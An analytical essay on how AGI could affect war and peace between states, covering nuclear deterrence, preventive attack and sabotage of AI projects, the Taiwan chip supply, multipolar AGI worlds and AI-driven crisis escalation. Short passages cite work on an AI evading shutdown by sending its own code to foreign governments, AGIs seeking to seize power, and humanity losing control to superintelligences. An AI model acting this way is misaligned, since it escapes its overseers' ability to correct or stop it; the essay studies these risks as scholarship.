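In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers with better sensors, sabotaging nuclear forces with swarms of tiny drones, and shooting down any missiles the enemy still managed to launch. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also regards a rival's superintelligence as a direct threat to other states' survival. People who study the question disagree widely. Delaney puts the chance that a country with the only superintelligence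 would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%, while a reader who had also looked into it put the chance below 10%.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would be unlikely to make a disarming strike safe, because the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment, using a plan nobody could test. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city.

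The defender can also respond with decoys, which are cheap. If AI made submarines easy to find in the ocean, a country could keep its missile submarines in a lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai. AI may also help a country hide its forces as much as it helps a rival find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception.

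Intercepting nuclear retaliation looks even harder than preventing it. Some missiles change course unpredictably in flight, and decoys can overwhelm defences. A country can also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that Russia has developed a nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part to get around American missile defences. Some of these methods would be dangerous in themselves. If governments hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, they might preserve deterrence but make accidents and theft more likely.

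AI might instead cripple the systems through which leaders order a launch. Fearon proposes disconnecting those systems from outside networks and encrypting radio messages with paper code tables. An attacker who got through would probably gain only some time, and would have to destroy the weapons before the enemy restored contact. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. But he complains that arguments of this kind are like Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules during play. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no policy could protect anyone from it. This is a fair criticism of how people argue about superintelligence, but it does not show that a superintelligence's powers would be modest.

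Patell and Guest, Coates, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani are similarly sceptical, holding that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions to be met together. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that military victory is not the same as control. The United States had more than enough force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

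The sceptics seem right about a well-prepared nuclear power with time to adapt. China is less well prepared than the United States. It had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, its missile submarines are noisier than American ones, and many of its missiles are in silos that satellites can photograph. It may also have little time to adapt, because software can improve in months and a submarine takes years to build. Fearon accepts that AGI could temporarily make a first strike more likely to succeed, though a leader would still have to risk his own cities on an untested plan. China therefore has some reason to fear an American lead even if a decisive advantage is unlikely.

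AI could also shift the balance over smaller stakes without affecting nuclear deterrence. Fearon thinks it might help a state take territory that its opponent values less than survival. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government that expected to lose such a contest later could have a reason to fight now, even if it felt safe from conquest.

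### How likely is an attack?

Leaders act on what they believe about AI, and they may overestimate or underestimate it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal or copy it and try to make better use of it. In that case, bombing the laboratories it hoped to learn from would make no sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

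In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that create pressure for a preventive attack and apply them to AGI. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Several of the reasons already given support this finding: nuclear retaliation would be ruinous, the benefits of AGI are uncertain, and a country that falls behind may catch up. The revised version also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

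The two-period example helps to explain why. Suppose a country without AGI expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 when its rival gets AGI. After subtracting 0.1 for losses from war, fighting is worth 0.9 and peace is worth up to 1, so the country does not fight. Now suppose a country that already has AGI expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 when its rival catches up. Fighting is worth 1.7 and peace is worth at most 1.4, so this country does fight. Both countries expect to lose the same amount of power, but the leader is much more likely to win the war. If the United States keeps its lead, it may therefore be more tempted than China to start a war.

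The United States has previously refrained from attacking rivals to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it, but decided against it. Israel, by contrast, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Israeli cases suggest that governments are more willing to attack countries with limited ability to retaliate. That is somewhat reassuring about China and the United States, but less so about a smaller country that tried to build AGI.

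The newsletter Import AI summarised the RAND research as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for researchers who warn governments about superintelligence, because a government that takes the warning seriously may regulate its own companies but may also see a rival's data centre as a threat to its own existence. Keeping leaders ignorant would do little to solve this, because they might learn the truth suddenly, in the middle of a race.

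### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return. A state that saw a rival trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would sabotage the attempt. It might start by covertly degrading the rival's training runs and, if that failed, physically destroy its data centres. Expecting sabotage, no state would try. They think the great powers are already close to deterring each other in this way. They want governments to spell out how they would escalate, and to put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

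MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than it looks. A nuclear power can wait to be attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state has to attack first, in peacetime, based on an estimate of what a rival's software will soon be able to do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers keep threatening to attack each other over AI, and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

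One difficulty is detecting an attempt at superintelligence. A large data centre is easy to see, but training an ordinary commercial model looks much the same, and a breakthrough may come from better algorithms without any new buildings. IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely anyway, because American companies' security is probably too weak to keep its spies out. The United States might learn less about a Chinese project. The threat of sabotage would also encourage both countries to hide or disperse their AI work, making detection harder.

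It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, without a single unmistakable event like a nuclear test. Mueller notes that an explicit red line lets an opponent come right up to it, and that leaders dislike commitments that take away their freedom of choice. American and Russian leaders have both failed to carry out threats to enforce red lines in the past decade. A vague red line avoids these problems, but a rival might cross it without realising.

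Once sabotage begins, either side may escalate. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would probably start a war. Covert sabotage is easier to deny, so the threat of punishment is less likely to deter it. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Even the threat of retaliation in kind might not deter sabotage, because a state that was losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own laboratories if the leader's were damaged too. Mueller and two RAND colleagues compare this to giving up a rook to take a queen.

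The resources needed for sabotage are also shrinking. AI did most of the work in the attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025, and an attacker who needs fewer experts can make more attempts. Mueller points out that strong defences deter only if attacking takes substantial resources, because otherwise a state loses little by trying an attack that will probably fail.

Breaking into a network does not necessarily stop an AI project, however. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because attackers could not predict the results and lacked enough experts. AI can more easily make up for the lack of experts than make the results predictable. A company that keeps copies of its model and data could restart a ruined training run within weeks or months, so an attacker would have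 to strike repeatedly. Making the AI industry more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller advise, would further reduce the benefit of sabotage.

Cheaper hacking will therefore help great powers sabotage each other's projects, but it gives little reason to think they will be safer, because it makes sabotage easier to start as well as to threaten. MAIM would be more stable if the two governments first agreed on what was forbidden. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a similar suggestion in Kreps and colleagues. He proposes that, in extreme cases, a coalition of states threaten force against anyone who breaks well-defined safety standards.

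### Would an attack be legitimate?

If China fired missiles at a data centre in Texas because it believed that the model being trained there would be superintelligent, the strike would violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. China could not justify it as self-defence, because no armed attack would have occurred, and none would be imminent merely because the model might one day help to plan one. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would be illegal for the same reasons. So would any use of force by Brundage's coalition without the Security Council's approval, which the United States and China could each veto.

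The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor began operating, because Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. A country that bombed a commercial AI project would have a weaker case than Israel, which had faced decades of open hostility from Iraq. But few governments objected when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

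A strike on a data centre could be lawful if a model running there was already carrying out cyberattacks serious enough to count as an armed attack and no milder response would stop them. The state that struck would then be defending itself against an ongoing attack rather than against capabilities the model might later develop.

A government might claim instead that it had to stop a reckless project before its builders lost control of it. International law lets states plead necessity when they face a grave and imminent peril. But the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, excluded breaches of the most fundamental norms from the plea. Lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among those norms, so the plea might excuse a minor intrusion into a company's network but not a bombing campaign.

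The president's domestic legal authority to attack depends on the method. Open missile strikes on China would be hard to justify even under the Office of Legal Counsel's loose test for using force without Congress, since nobody could be confident that a fight with a nuclear power would stay small. Congress should vote before any such strike. Covert sabotage, which seems the most likely kind of attack, needs no vote, so the people who might object would have the least say over it.

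Walzer's conditions for justly striking first include a rival's manifest intent to injure and active preparation to do so. An ambition to lead the world in AI does not meet them, though politicians who talk about using AI to dominate their rivals make it easier to argue that the first is met. Walzer has also suggested that force short of war needs a more permissive standard than war itself. Sabotage that ruined a training run and killed nobody might meet such a standard if the project really endangered millions of people. That claim of danger would be less convincing if the government making it were racing to build the same thing itself.

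### Taiwan's chips

TSMC makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. China could therefore slow American AI by blockading Taiwan or destroying the factories, without attacking an American data centre. If American computing power would otherwise double every year and all the new chips came from Taiwan, then after one year of blockade the United States would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years a quarter. The real loss would be smaller, because TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. A blockade would also do little against a project that was months from success and already had its chips, so it would make most sense to a government that expected the race to last for years.

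People in Taiwan often say that their chip industry protects them, because China would not attack factories it depends on. American export controls have weakened that argument by denying Chinese companies TSMC's best AI chips. If the factories stopped, China would now lose less advanced computing power than the United States would, but it would still lose many ordinary chips and much of its foreign trade. China also could not simply seize the factories and run them, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and software, and on engineers who might flee.

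Like the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, the controls could also convince a rival that its position will only get worse. But Japan could not produce the oil it needed, whereas China is building its own chip industry and Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls.

Taiwan is also harder to bargain over because of its chips. In the two-period example, the rising state keeps the peace by making a big concession before it becomes strong. Fearon and Powell both discuss cases where states bargain over a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia's territory in 1938, and giving it up makes the next demand harder to resist. If Washington abandoned Taiwan to reassure Beijing about American AI, it would give China control of most of the United States' supply of advanced chips. Moving the factories to Arizona would ease this problem but also remove one American motive for defending the island.

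No public evidence shows that Beijing has considered attacking Taiwan for the sake of AI, and China claimed the island for decades before advanced chips existed. Mueller suggests that in a war that began over Taiwan's status, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it, which seems more likely than a war started over AI. If chips did help start a war, they would probably affect when China attacked more than whether it wanted to. The Anti-Secession Law lets China's leaders judge when peaceful unification has become impossible, so they could go to war out of fear of American AI and still give unification as the reason.

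## Whether several AGI powers could live in peace

Preventive war is most tempting while one state is ahead and another expects to lose ground. If nobody attacks during that period, the United States and China may both have AGI eventually, and other states and companies may follow. This would be a multipolar AGI world, in which several actors have AGI and none dominates. These actors might deter each other, as nuclear powers have done, or they might have more rivals to fear. They might also leave each other alone and attack countries without AGI.

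### Who might hold AGI

The United States and China are the most likely to build AGI, but neither could easily keep it to itself. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and China has strong reasons to prepare likewise.

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe a future they call the Wild Frontier, in which AGI spreads far beyond the great powers. In this future, advanced chips are widely available, and AGI spreads because developers release powerful models, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheap. Falling costs might be enough even without theft. If a model cost $10 billion to build and the price halved every year, it would cost about $300 million after five years and $10 million after ten.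 Rendall and colleagues also mention the possibility that an AI trying to avoid being shut down might send its own code to foreign governments.

Countries with the same AGI would not be equally powerful, because one with 1% of America's chips could run only about 1% as many copies of it. By the time that country had a cheap AGI, the leading powers would probably have something better. A company would count as a separate power only if its government could not control it, or chose not to.

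CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* classes countries such as India, Japan and South Korea, along with the European Union and the Gulf states, as middle AI powers, which hope to depend less on the United States and China by leading in one part of the industry, such as chips or energy. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests four strategies: specialising in this way, siding with a superpower, pooling resources with other countries, or using AI from several suppliers. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* is more pessimistic, giving middle powers little chance of competing to build superintelligence and little ability to pressure the superpowers on their own.

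Middle powers probably can't build a frontier model, but some have leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs. Such leverage weakens once a superpower has enough chips or can make the machines itself, so a government that wants guaranteed access to AGI in exchange for its cooperation should ask early. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, which may protect them from invasion better than a second-rate AGI would.

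### Are two powers safer than many?

Political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether two great powers are less likely to fight than several. They call a world with two great powers bipolar and one with three or more multipolar, but writers on AI often use "multipolar" for any number above one.

Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that a world with two great powers is safer than one with many. When there are many, each can misjudge who will oppose it, as German leaders did before both world wars. Allies of similar strength can also drag each other into war. In 1914 Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse, because it would then have stood alone in the middle of Europe. When there are only two great powers, the leader of an alliance has more freedom. The United States forced Britain and France to stop their attack on Egypt over the Suez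 Canal in 1956, and could do so because it did not depend on them for its own safety.

The Iran war shows that a strong ally does not always use this freedom. Israel depended on American support far more than the reverse, yet Marco Rubio said the United States attacked partly because Israel was about to. AGI might make restraint even harder if it made small allies strong.

Waltz accepts that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he thinks this is less dangerous than miscalculation, since at worst it wastes money on weapons and leads to limited wars. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent another world war, but it is less reassuring about illegitimate wars, because many of them are limited. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, for example, was an act of aggression that did not threaten the peace between the superpowers.

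Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that a world with many powers is safer than one with two. With only two camps, every dispute sets the same enemies against each other. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Each government also has to divide its attention among several rivals, so arms races should be slower.

Dividing attention among several rivals slows an arms race only if governments react less overall. In Richardson's model of an arms race, each country reacts to its rival's weapons with some strength k. If five equal countries each divide that reaction among four rivals, each rival provokes only a quarter as much, but the total reaction is still k and the race is just as unstable as one between two countries.

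Frank Wayman showed in *Bipolarity and War* that the two sides of the debate were partly arguing about different things. Military power can be concentrated in two states, and alliances can divide the world into two hostile camps, but either can happen without the other. Wayman examined how each was related to war, using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. When two states held most of the power, wars were smaller. Two tight camps made war more likely in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth.

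These are correlations from a small number of historical periods. The data include only about twenty years of the Cold War, when nuclear weapons may have done more to keep the peace than the number of powers did. Still, if Wayman is right, the safest arrangement would be two leading AGI powers and many other countries with ties to both. In Pavel and colleagues' "Cold War 2" scenario, Washington and Beijing instead try to lock other countries into their own AGI systems, which would create the two camps that Wayman associates with war.

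### What each extra power adds

Among n powers, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could fight. The table assumes that each pair has an independent 1% chance of war each year, and that each power has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement.

| AGI powers | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in a year | Chance that every power keeps the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 59% |
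| 10 | 45 | 36% | 35% |

Some pairs of countries are much more likely to fight than others. Britain and France could both have AGI without anyone expecting a war between them. The danger depends on how many pairs are hostile. If two AGI powers are already hostile, a third that feared both could triple the danger by raising the number of hostile pairs from one to three, while a third that was friendly with both would add little.

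Having more AGI powers also makes it harder to identify an attacker. If only two countries can build a certain cyberweapon and one of them is hit, it knows whom to blame, but if five can build it, the victim has four suspects. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 30 if punished. The threat of punishment deters the attack only if the attacker expects at least a one-in-three chance of being punished, and a victim guessing among four suspects would be right a quarter of the time. Good forensic evidence would solve this problem, but AI may help attackers plant false evidence. A third country could also stage an attack to start a war between two of its rivals.

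*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several AGIs has an incentive to seize power, some conflict is unavoidable, because its first move forces the others to react. The paper's proofs cover only one AGI facing one human side. When there are several powers, the others can join forces against an aggressor, and the prospect of this may deter it from acting. Such deterrence works best when they agree on who the aggressor is.

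### Can the others defend themselves in time?

The first state to get AGI might disable its rivals before they could protect themselves. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have modelled this race for AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the same arithmetic applies to states that use AGI as a weapon. It depends on three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack (A), how long the rival needs to build a defence (D), and how far the rival lags behind (L). Counting from the day the leader's AGI is ready, the attack comes at time A and the defence is in place at time L + D. The leader can therefore disable its rival if:

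A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes ten weeks to prepare. A rival that is four weeks behind and needs three weeks to build a defence has it ready by week seven, so both powers survive. If the rival is eight weeks behind, its defence is not ready until week eleven and the attack succeeds. A rival that lags by more than ten weeks loses no matter how quickly it can build a defence.

A leader that could win may still choose not to attack. If it values sole dominance at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 50, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If failure would bring nuclear retaliation, which it values at −400, the chance of success has to be above 92%.

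Additional rivals create more possible wars, but they can also make seeking dominance less attractive, because the attacker has to defeat all of them. In this example, a leader with a 95% chance of disabling a single nuclear rival would attack. If it faced four such rivals and its chances against each were independent, it would have only an 81% chance of disabling them all, so it would hold back.

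In the model, doubt about who is ahead also encourages defence, since a state that attacks while behind may be destroyed before it finishes. Rendall and colleagues worry, by contrast, that two states might go to war because each was confident of winning. Doubt restrains a government that fears it is behind, but governments are often too confident.

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that a defence, once finished, works forever. Real states would have to keep updating their defences as rivals invented new attacks, repeating the same race every few months. Several AGI powers could therefore continue to coexist only if defending remained easy enough compared with attacking.

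The balance between attack and defence may differ between weapons. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender has not fixed the flaw the attacker found. If both find all 100, the defender can fix them all. Better AI could therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, provided that owners install the fixes. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, because a government would have to protect millions of people from a disease it had never seen. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so strong defences against cyberattacks will not protect a country that cannot defend itself against biological ones.

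A short lag gives the second power a better chance to defend itself, but in Armstrong's model of the race, a close rival also makes the leader neglect safety. The conditions that let several powers survive could therefore make each of their AIs more dangerous.

### How several powers could become one

A multipolar world can end without conquest. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could pull far ahead of every other country through economic growth alone.

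Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce still more output. If each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, an economy that starts at Y₀ has this output after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they first grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and about 1.3. After 49 years they are 100 and about 2, and the larger country produces 98% of the total. The formula gives infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then, but the gap would already be huge.

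This version assumes that countries neither trade nor learn from each other. If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows as one large economy, and a country can outgrow it only by starting with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison seems generous, since Britain's share started small and had much more room to grow. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could outgrow the rest more easily if they stayed united.

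No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a sharp temporary loss if growth were fast enough to make it up within months. He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American companies would make a lot of money by using AGI to run factories in Germany or Japan, which would put the new machines in those countries too. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks Washington is most likely to do this as part of a bloc against authoritarian states, or after a small group has seized power.

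A bloc might also hesitate to leave other partners behind because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together. A single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a breakaway.

Davidson says that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much, and he calls his own conclusions tentative. But even a rival that thought outgrowth unlikely might not want to wait to find out. A war to stop the leader's growth would be preventive and would violate the UN Charter. Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses of this kind, but they may be the main reason that outgrowth would not stay peaceful.

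A state with a temporary lead could make it permanent by capturing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that captured most of the rest would be far richer than everyone else combined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but lawyers disagree about how much it limits the use of resources there.

A single company could even try to outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubles them every month for nine months, which leaves it with $512 trillion, against about $400 trillion for everyone else. He considers this unlikely, partly because he expects each doubling to take closer to a year just after AGI, and because the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

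The powers could instead merge their projects by agreement. A joint project might remove the fear that one of them would use AGI against the others, and Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help states make promises they cannot break. But a weaker state might join only because it would otherwise be destroyed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by threatening illegal force is void, so a merger forced in this way would have no legal standing and would amount to conquest.

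Finally, all the human powers could lose control to AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, ten independent ones have a 65% chance of including at least one that does. However, they would not be independent if their developers used similar methods, and if they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that several AIs might fight a long war in which humans were bystanders. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI that began with good goals might not keep them while competing against AIs that did not share them.

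### Where would illegitimate wars happen?

States without AGI would be the most likely victims. A war between AGI powers could destroy both, whereas a country with neither AGI nor nuclear weapons could do little to a great power except resist occupation. The United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other during the Cold War, but both invaded weaker countries.

During the Cold War, rivalry between the superpowers sometimes protected weaker countries. In 1956 the United States made Britain and France leave Egypt, partly because it feared that the Arab states would turn to Moscow. Around the same time, Soviet tanks crushed a revolution in Hungary, and the United States did not intervene because it did not want to fight over a country in the Soviet sphere. Several AGI powers would probably behave similarly. A country that two of them wanted as an ally might be fairly safe,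 while one that everybody considered part of a single power's sphere would be in more danger.

If middle powers relied on a patron's AGI, the patron could attack a neighbour and expect their help, or threaten to cut off their systems if they objected. A government that tried to protect itself by building its own AGI or nuclear weapons might provoke an attack like Israel's on Iraq's reactor.

Proxy wars would become easier to wage. A great power has to ship rifles to a militia, but it can send targeting software anywhere in seconds and give the same software to a hundred militias. It could also use an AI to plan a militia's attacks without sending advisers. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had illegally used force by arming and training rebels in Nicaragua, but that merely giving them money was not a use of force. Providing an AI that chooses targets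 seems much closer to training than to funding. A government could still deny providing one, and an American president might order it as covert action.

Pavel and colleagues built eight scenarios around how many actors develop AGI and who gains from it, and revised them after interviewing 26 experts. They looked for outcomes with large effects, so the scenarios are not forecasts. In one scenario, Cold War 2, the United States and China have similar AGI and face each other around Taiwan with drones and autonomous ships. The main danger in this scenario is a war that neither planned.

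In the Wild Frontier, militant groups and criminals have AGI as well. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest threat AGI poses to security may be helping small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. A state that suffered such an attack might bomb the country where the group was hiding. The United States claims a right to do this when the host government is unwilling or unable to act, but many lawyers reject the claim. The host government might also be innocent, since a group with a stolen AGI could work from almost anywhere.

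In the Corked Bottle scenario, an AI disaster leads to a treaty that restricts AGI, and both great powers secretly break it. Each could then present an attack on the other's hidden laboratories as enforcement of the treaty. Such an attack would still be illegal without authorisation from the Security Council, and the attacker would itself be breaking the treaty.

### One AGI power or several?

William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with a single dominant state tends towards peace, because rivals don't challenge a leader they have no hope of defeating, and the leader has reason to settle quarrels among the rest. Nuno Monteiro replies in *Unrest Assured* that the leader can still fight countries too weak to deter it. The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. By his figures, those two decades accounted for more than a quarter of the country's time at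 war, though they made up less than a tenth of its history.

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for most of those years, so the record depends heavily on two long occupations. It also includes wars that passed some of the tests of legitimacy. The Security Council authorised the 1991 war to free Kuwait, and most governments accepted the American claim of self-defence in Afghanistan. But the United States was powerful enough to fight over Kosovo and invade Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval.

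Monteiro counts a country as a major power if it could plausibly avoid defeat in a defensive war, which puts North Korea in the same category as China. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked North Korea since that country acquired them. If a dominant AGI power could disarm nuclear states, the countries it could attack would include North Korea and perhaps China.

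Monteiro's theory would stop applying at that point, because it assumes that the leading state is much stronger than the others but cannot control them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could control them, and it might hardly need to fight, because other governments would obey its threats. The world would then look peaceful if judged by the number of wars. But the UN Charter bans threatening force as well as using it, so a dominant state could routinely break the central rule of international law without fighting.

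Whether one AGI power would be better than several also depends on whether the number of wars or the number of deaths matters more. Suppose a dominant state would fight five illegitimate wars a century, each killing 100,000 people, and competition among several powers would reduce this to two. Having several powers would then save 300,000 lives a century. But if a war among them would kill 100 million people, a 0.3% chance of such a war in a century would cancel that benefit. The true chance is probably higher. If so, having several powers would reduce the number of illegitimate wars in this example but increase expected deaths.

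These calculations favour a single power too much because they treat its behaviour as fixed. Its government might become far worse after a coup or a bad succession, and no foreign state could resist it or shelter its opponents. If there are several powers, each can at least outlast the others' worst leaders. A good dominant state could do things that rivals cannot, such as stopping a massacre without fear of starting a larger war, but nobody can guarantee that it will stay good.

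Several AGI powers therefore seem preferable to one if their defences are strong enough to last. If attacking is much easier than defending, they would probably end up in a war that left one winner, which would combine the dangers of war between powers with those of a single dominant power. Stronger defences for countries without AGI would help in either case, since a middle power that can secure its networks and shoot down cheap drones is a less tempting target. But the best defences would probably come from the AGI powers, which have little reason to sell defences that work against them.

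## How AI could turn a crisis into a war

The United States and China could also end up in a war that neither had planned. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI systems could help cause such a war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

If China began a large exercise around Taiwan and a nearby American destroyer stopped answering its radio, both governments could use AI over the next few hours to track each other's forces, interpret their actions and suggest responses. Some drones and cyber tools could respond without human approval. A mistake at any of these points could lead to the first shot.

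### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles.

Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose software detects 99% of preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without them. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If the chance rises to one in 100 during a crisis and the false-alarm rate stays the same, 91% are real. But a frightened enemy may disperse its missiles and call up reservists to protect itself. These steps can look like preparations for an attack, so the false-alarm rate may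 rise too. If it rises to one day in 20, only 17% of alarms are real, but an officer who assumed the peacetime rate would still put the figure at 91%.

Developers also have few examples to train such software on, because no two nuclear powers have fought a major war. They have to use exercises, smaller wars and synthetic data, and cannot know how closely these resemble a major war between nuclear powers.

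### Deception and shared blind spots

Analysts have to work out what an alarm means, and an enemy may be trying to mislead them. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies used dummy tanks and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the invasion would come at Calais. Fooling software may be easier than fooling commanders, because anyone with a copy can test thousands of deceptions in private until one works. American intelligence agencies can download the same DeepSeek and Qwen models that the PLA uses, although the PLA's own versions may respond differently.

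Governments usually protect themselves against a bad analyst by asking several. If three agencies each misread the evidence 10% of the time, and do so independently, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. If they all rely on the same AI model, they could all be wrong as often as once in ten, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Deference to the machine

People who make the final decision may still trust software too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and a comparison group of 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets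 switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make this a bigger problem than following incorrect advice. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds used to calculate it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

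The cadets' low rate of deference is encouraging, but they were classifying aircraft and could check the AI's answer against a picture. A president who reads an AI's summary of 10,000 intercepted messages has no such check. The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so officials who overstated how well a system was tested could undo much of an officer's caution.

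Deference to software can be hard to notice. If the software drafts the list of options and omits a phone call to Beijing, a president can reject every option without considering the call. The software might also make victory look easy, as it may have before the Iran war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI could seem to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leadership at once. That belief is especially dangerous in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other will strike first.

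### Automatic replies and lost time

When John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, he and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. They kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. With only an hour to decide, he might well have ordered the strike.

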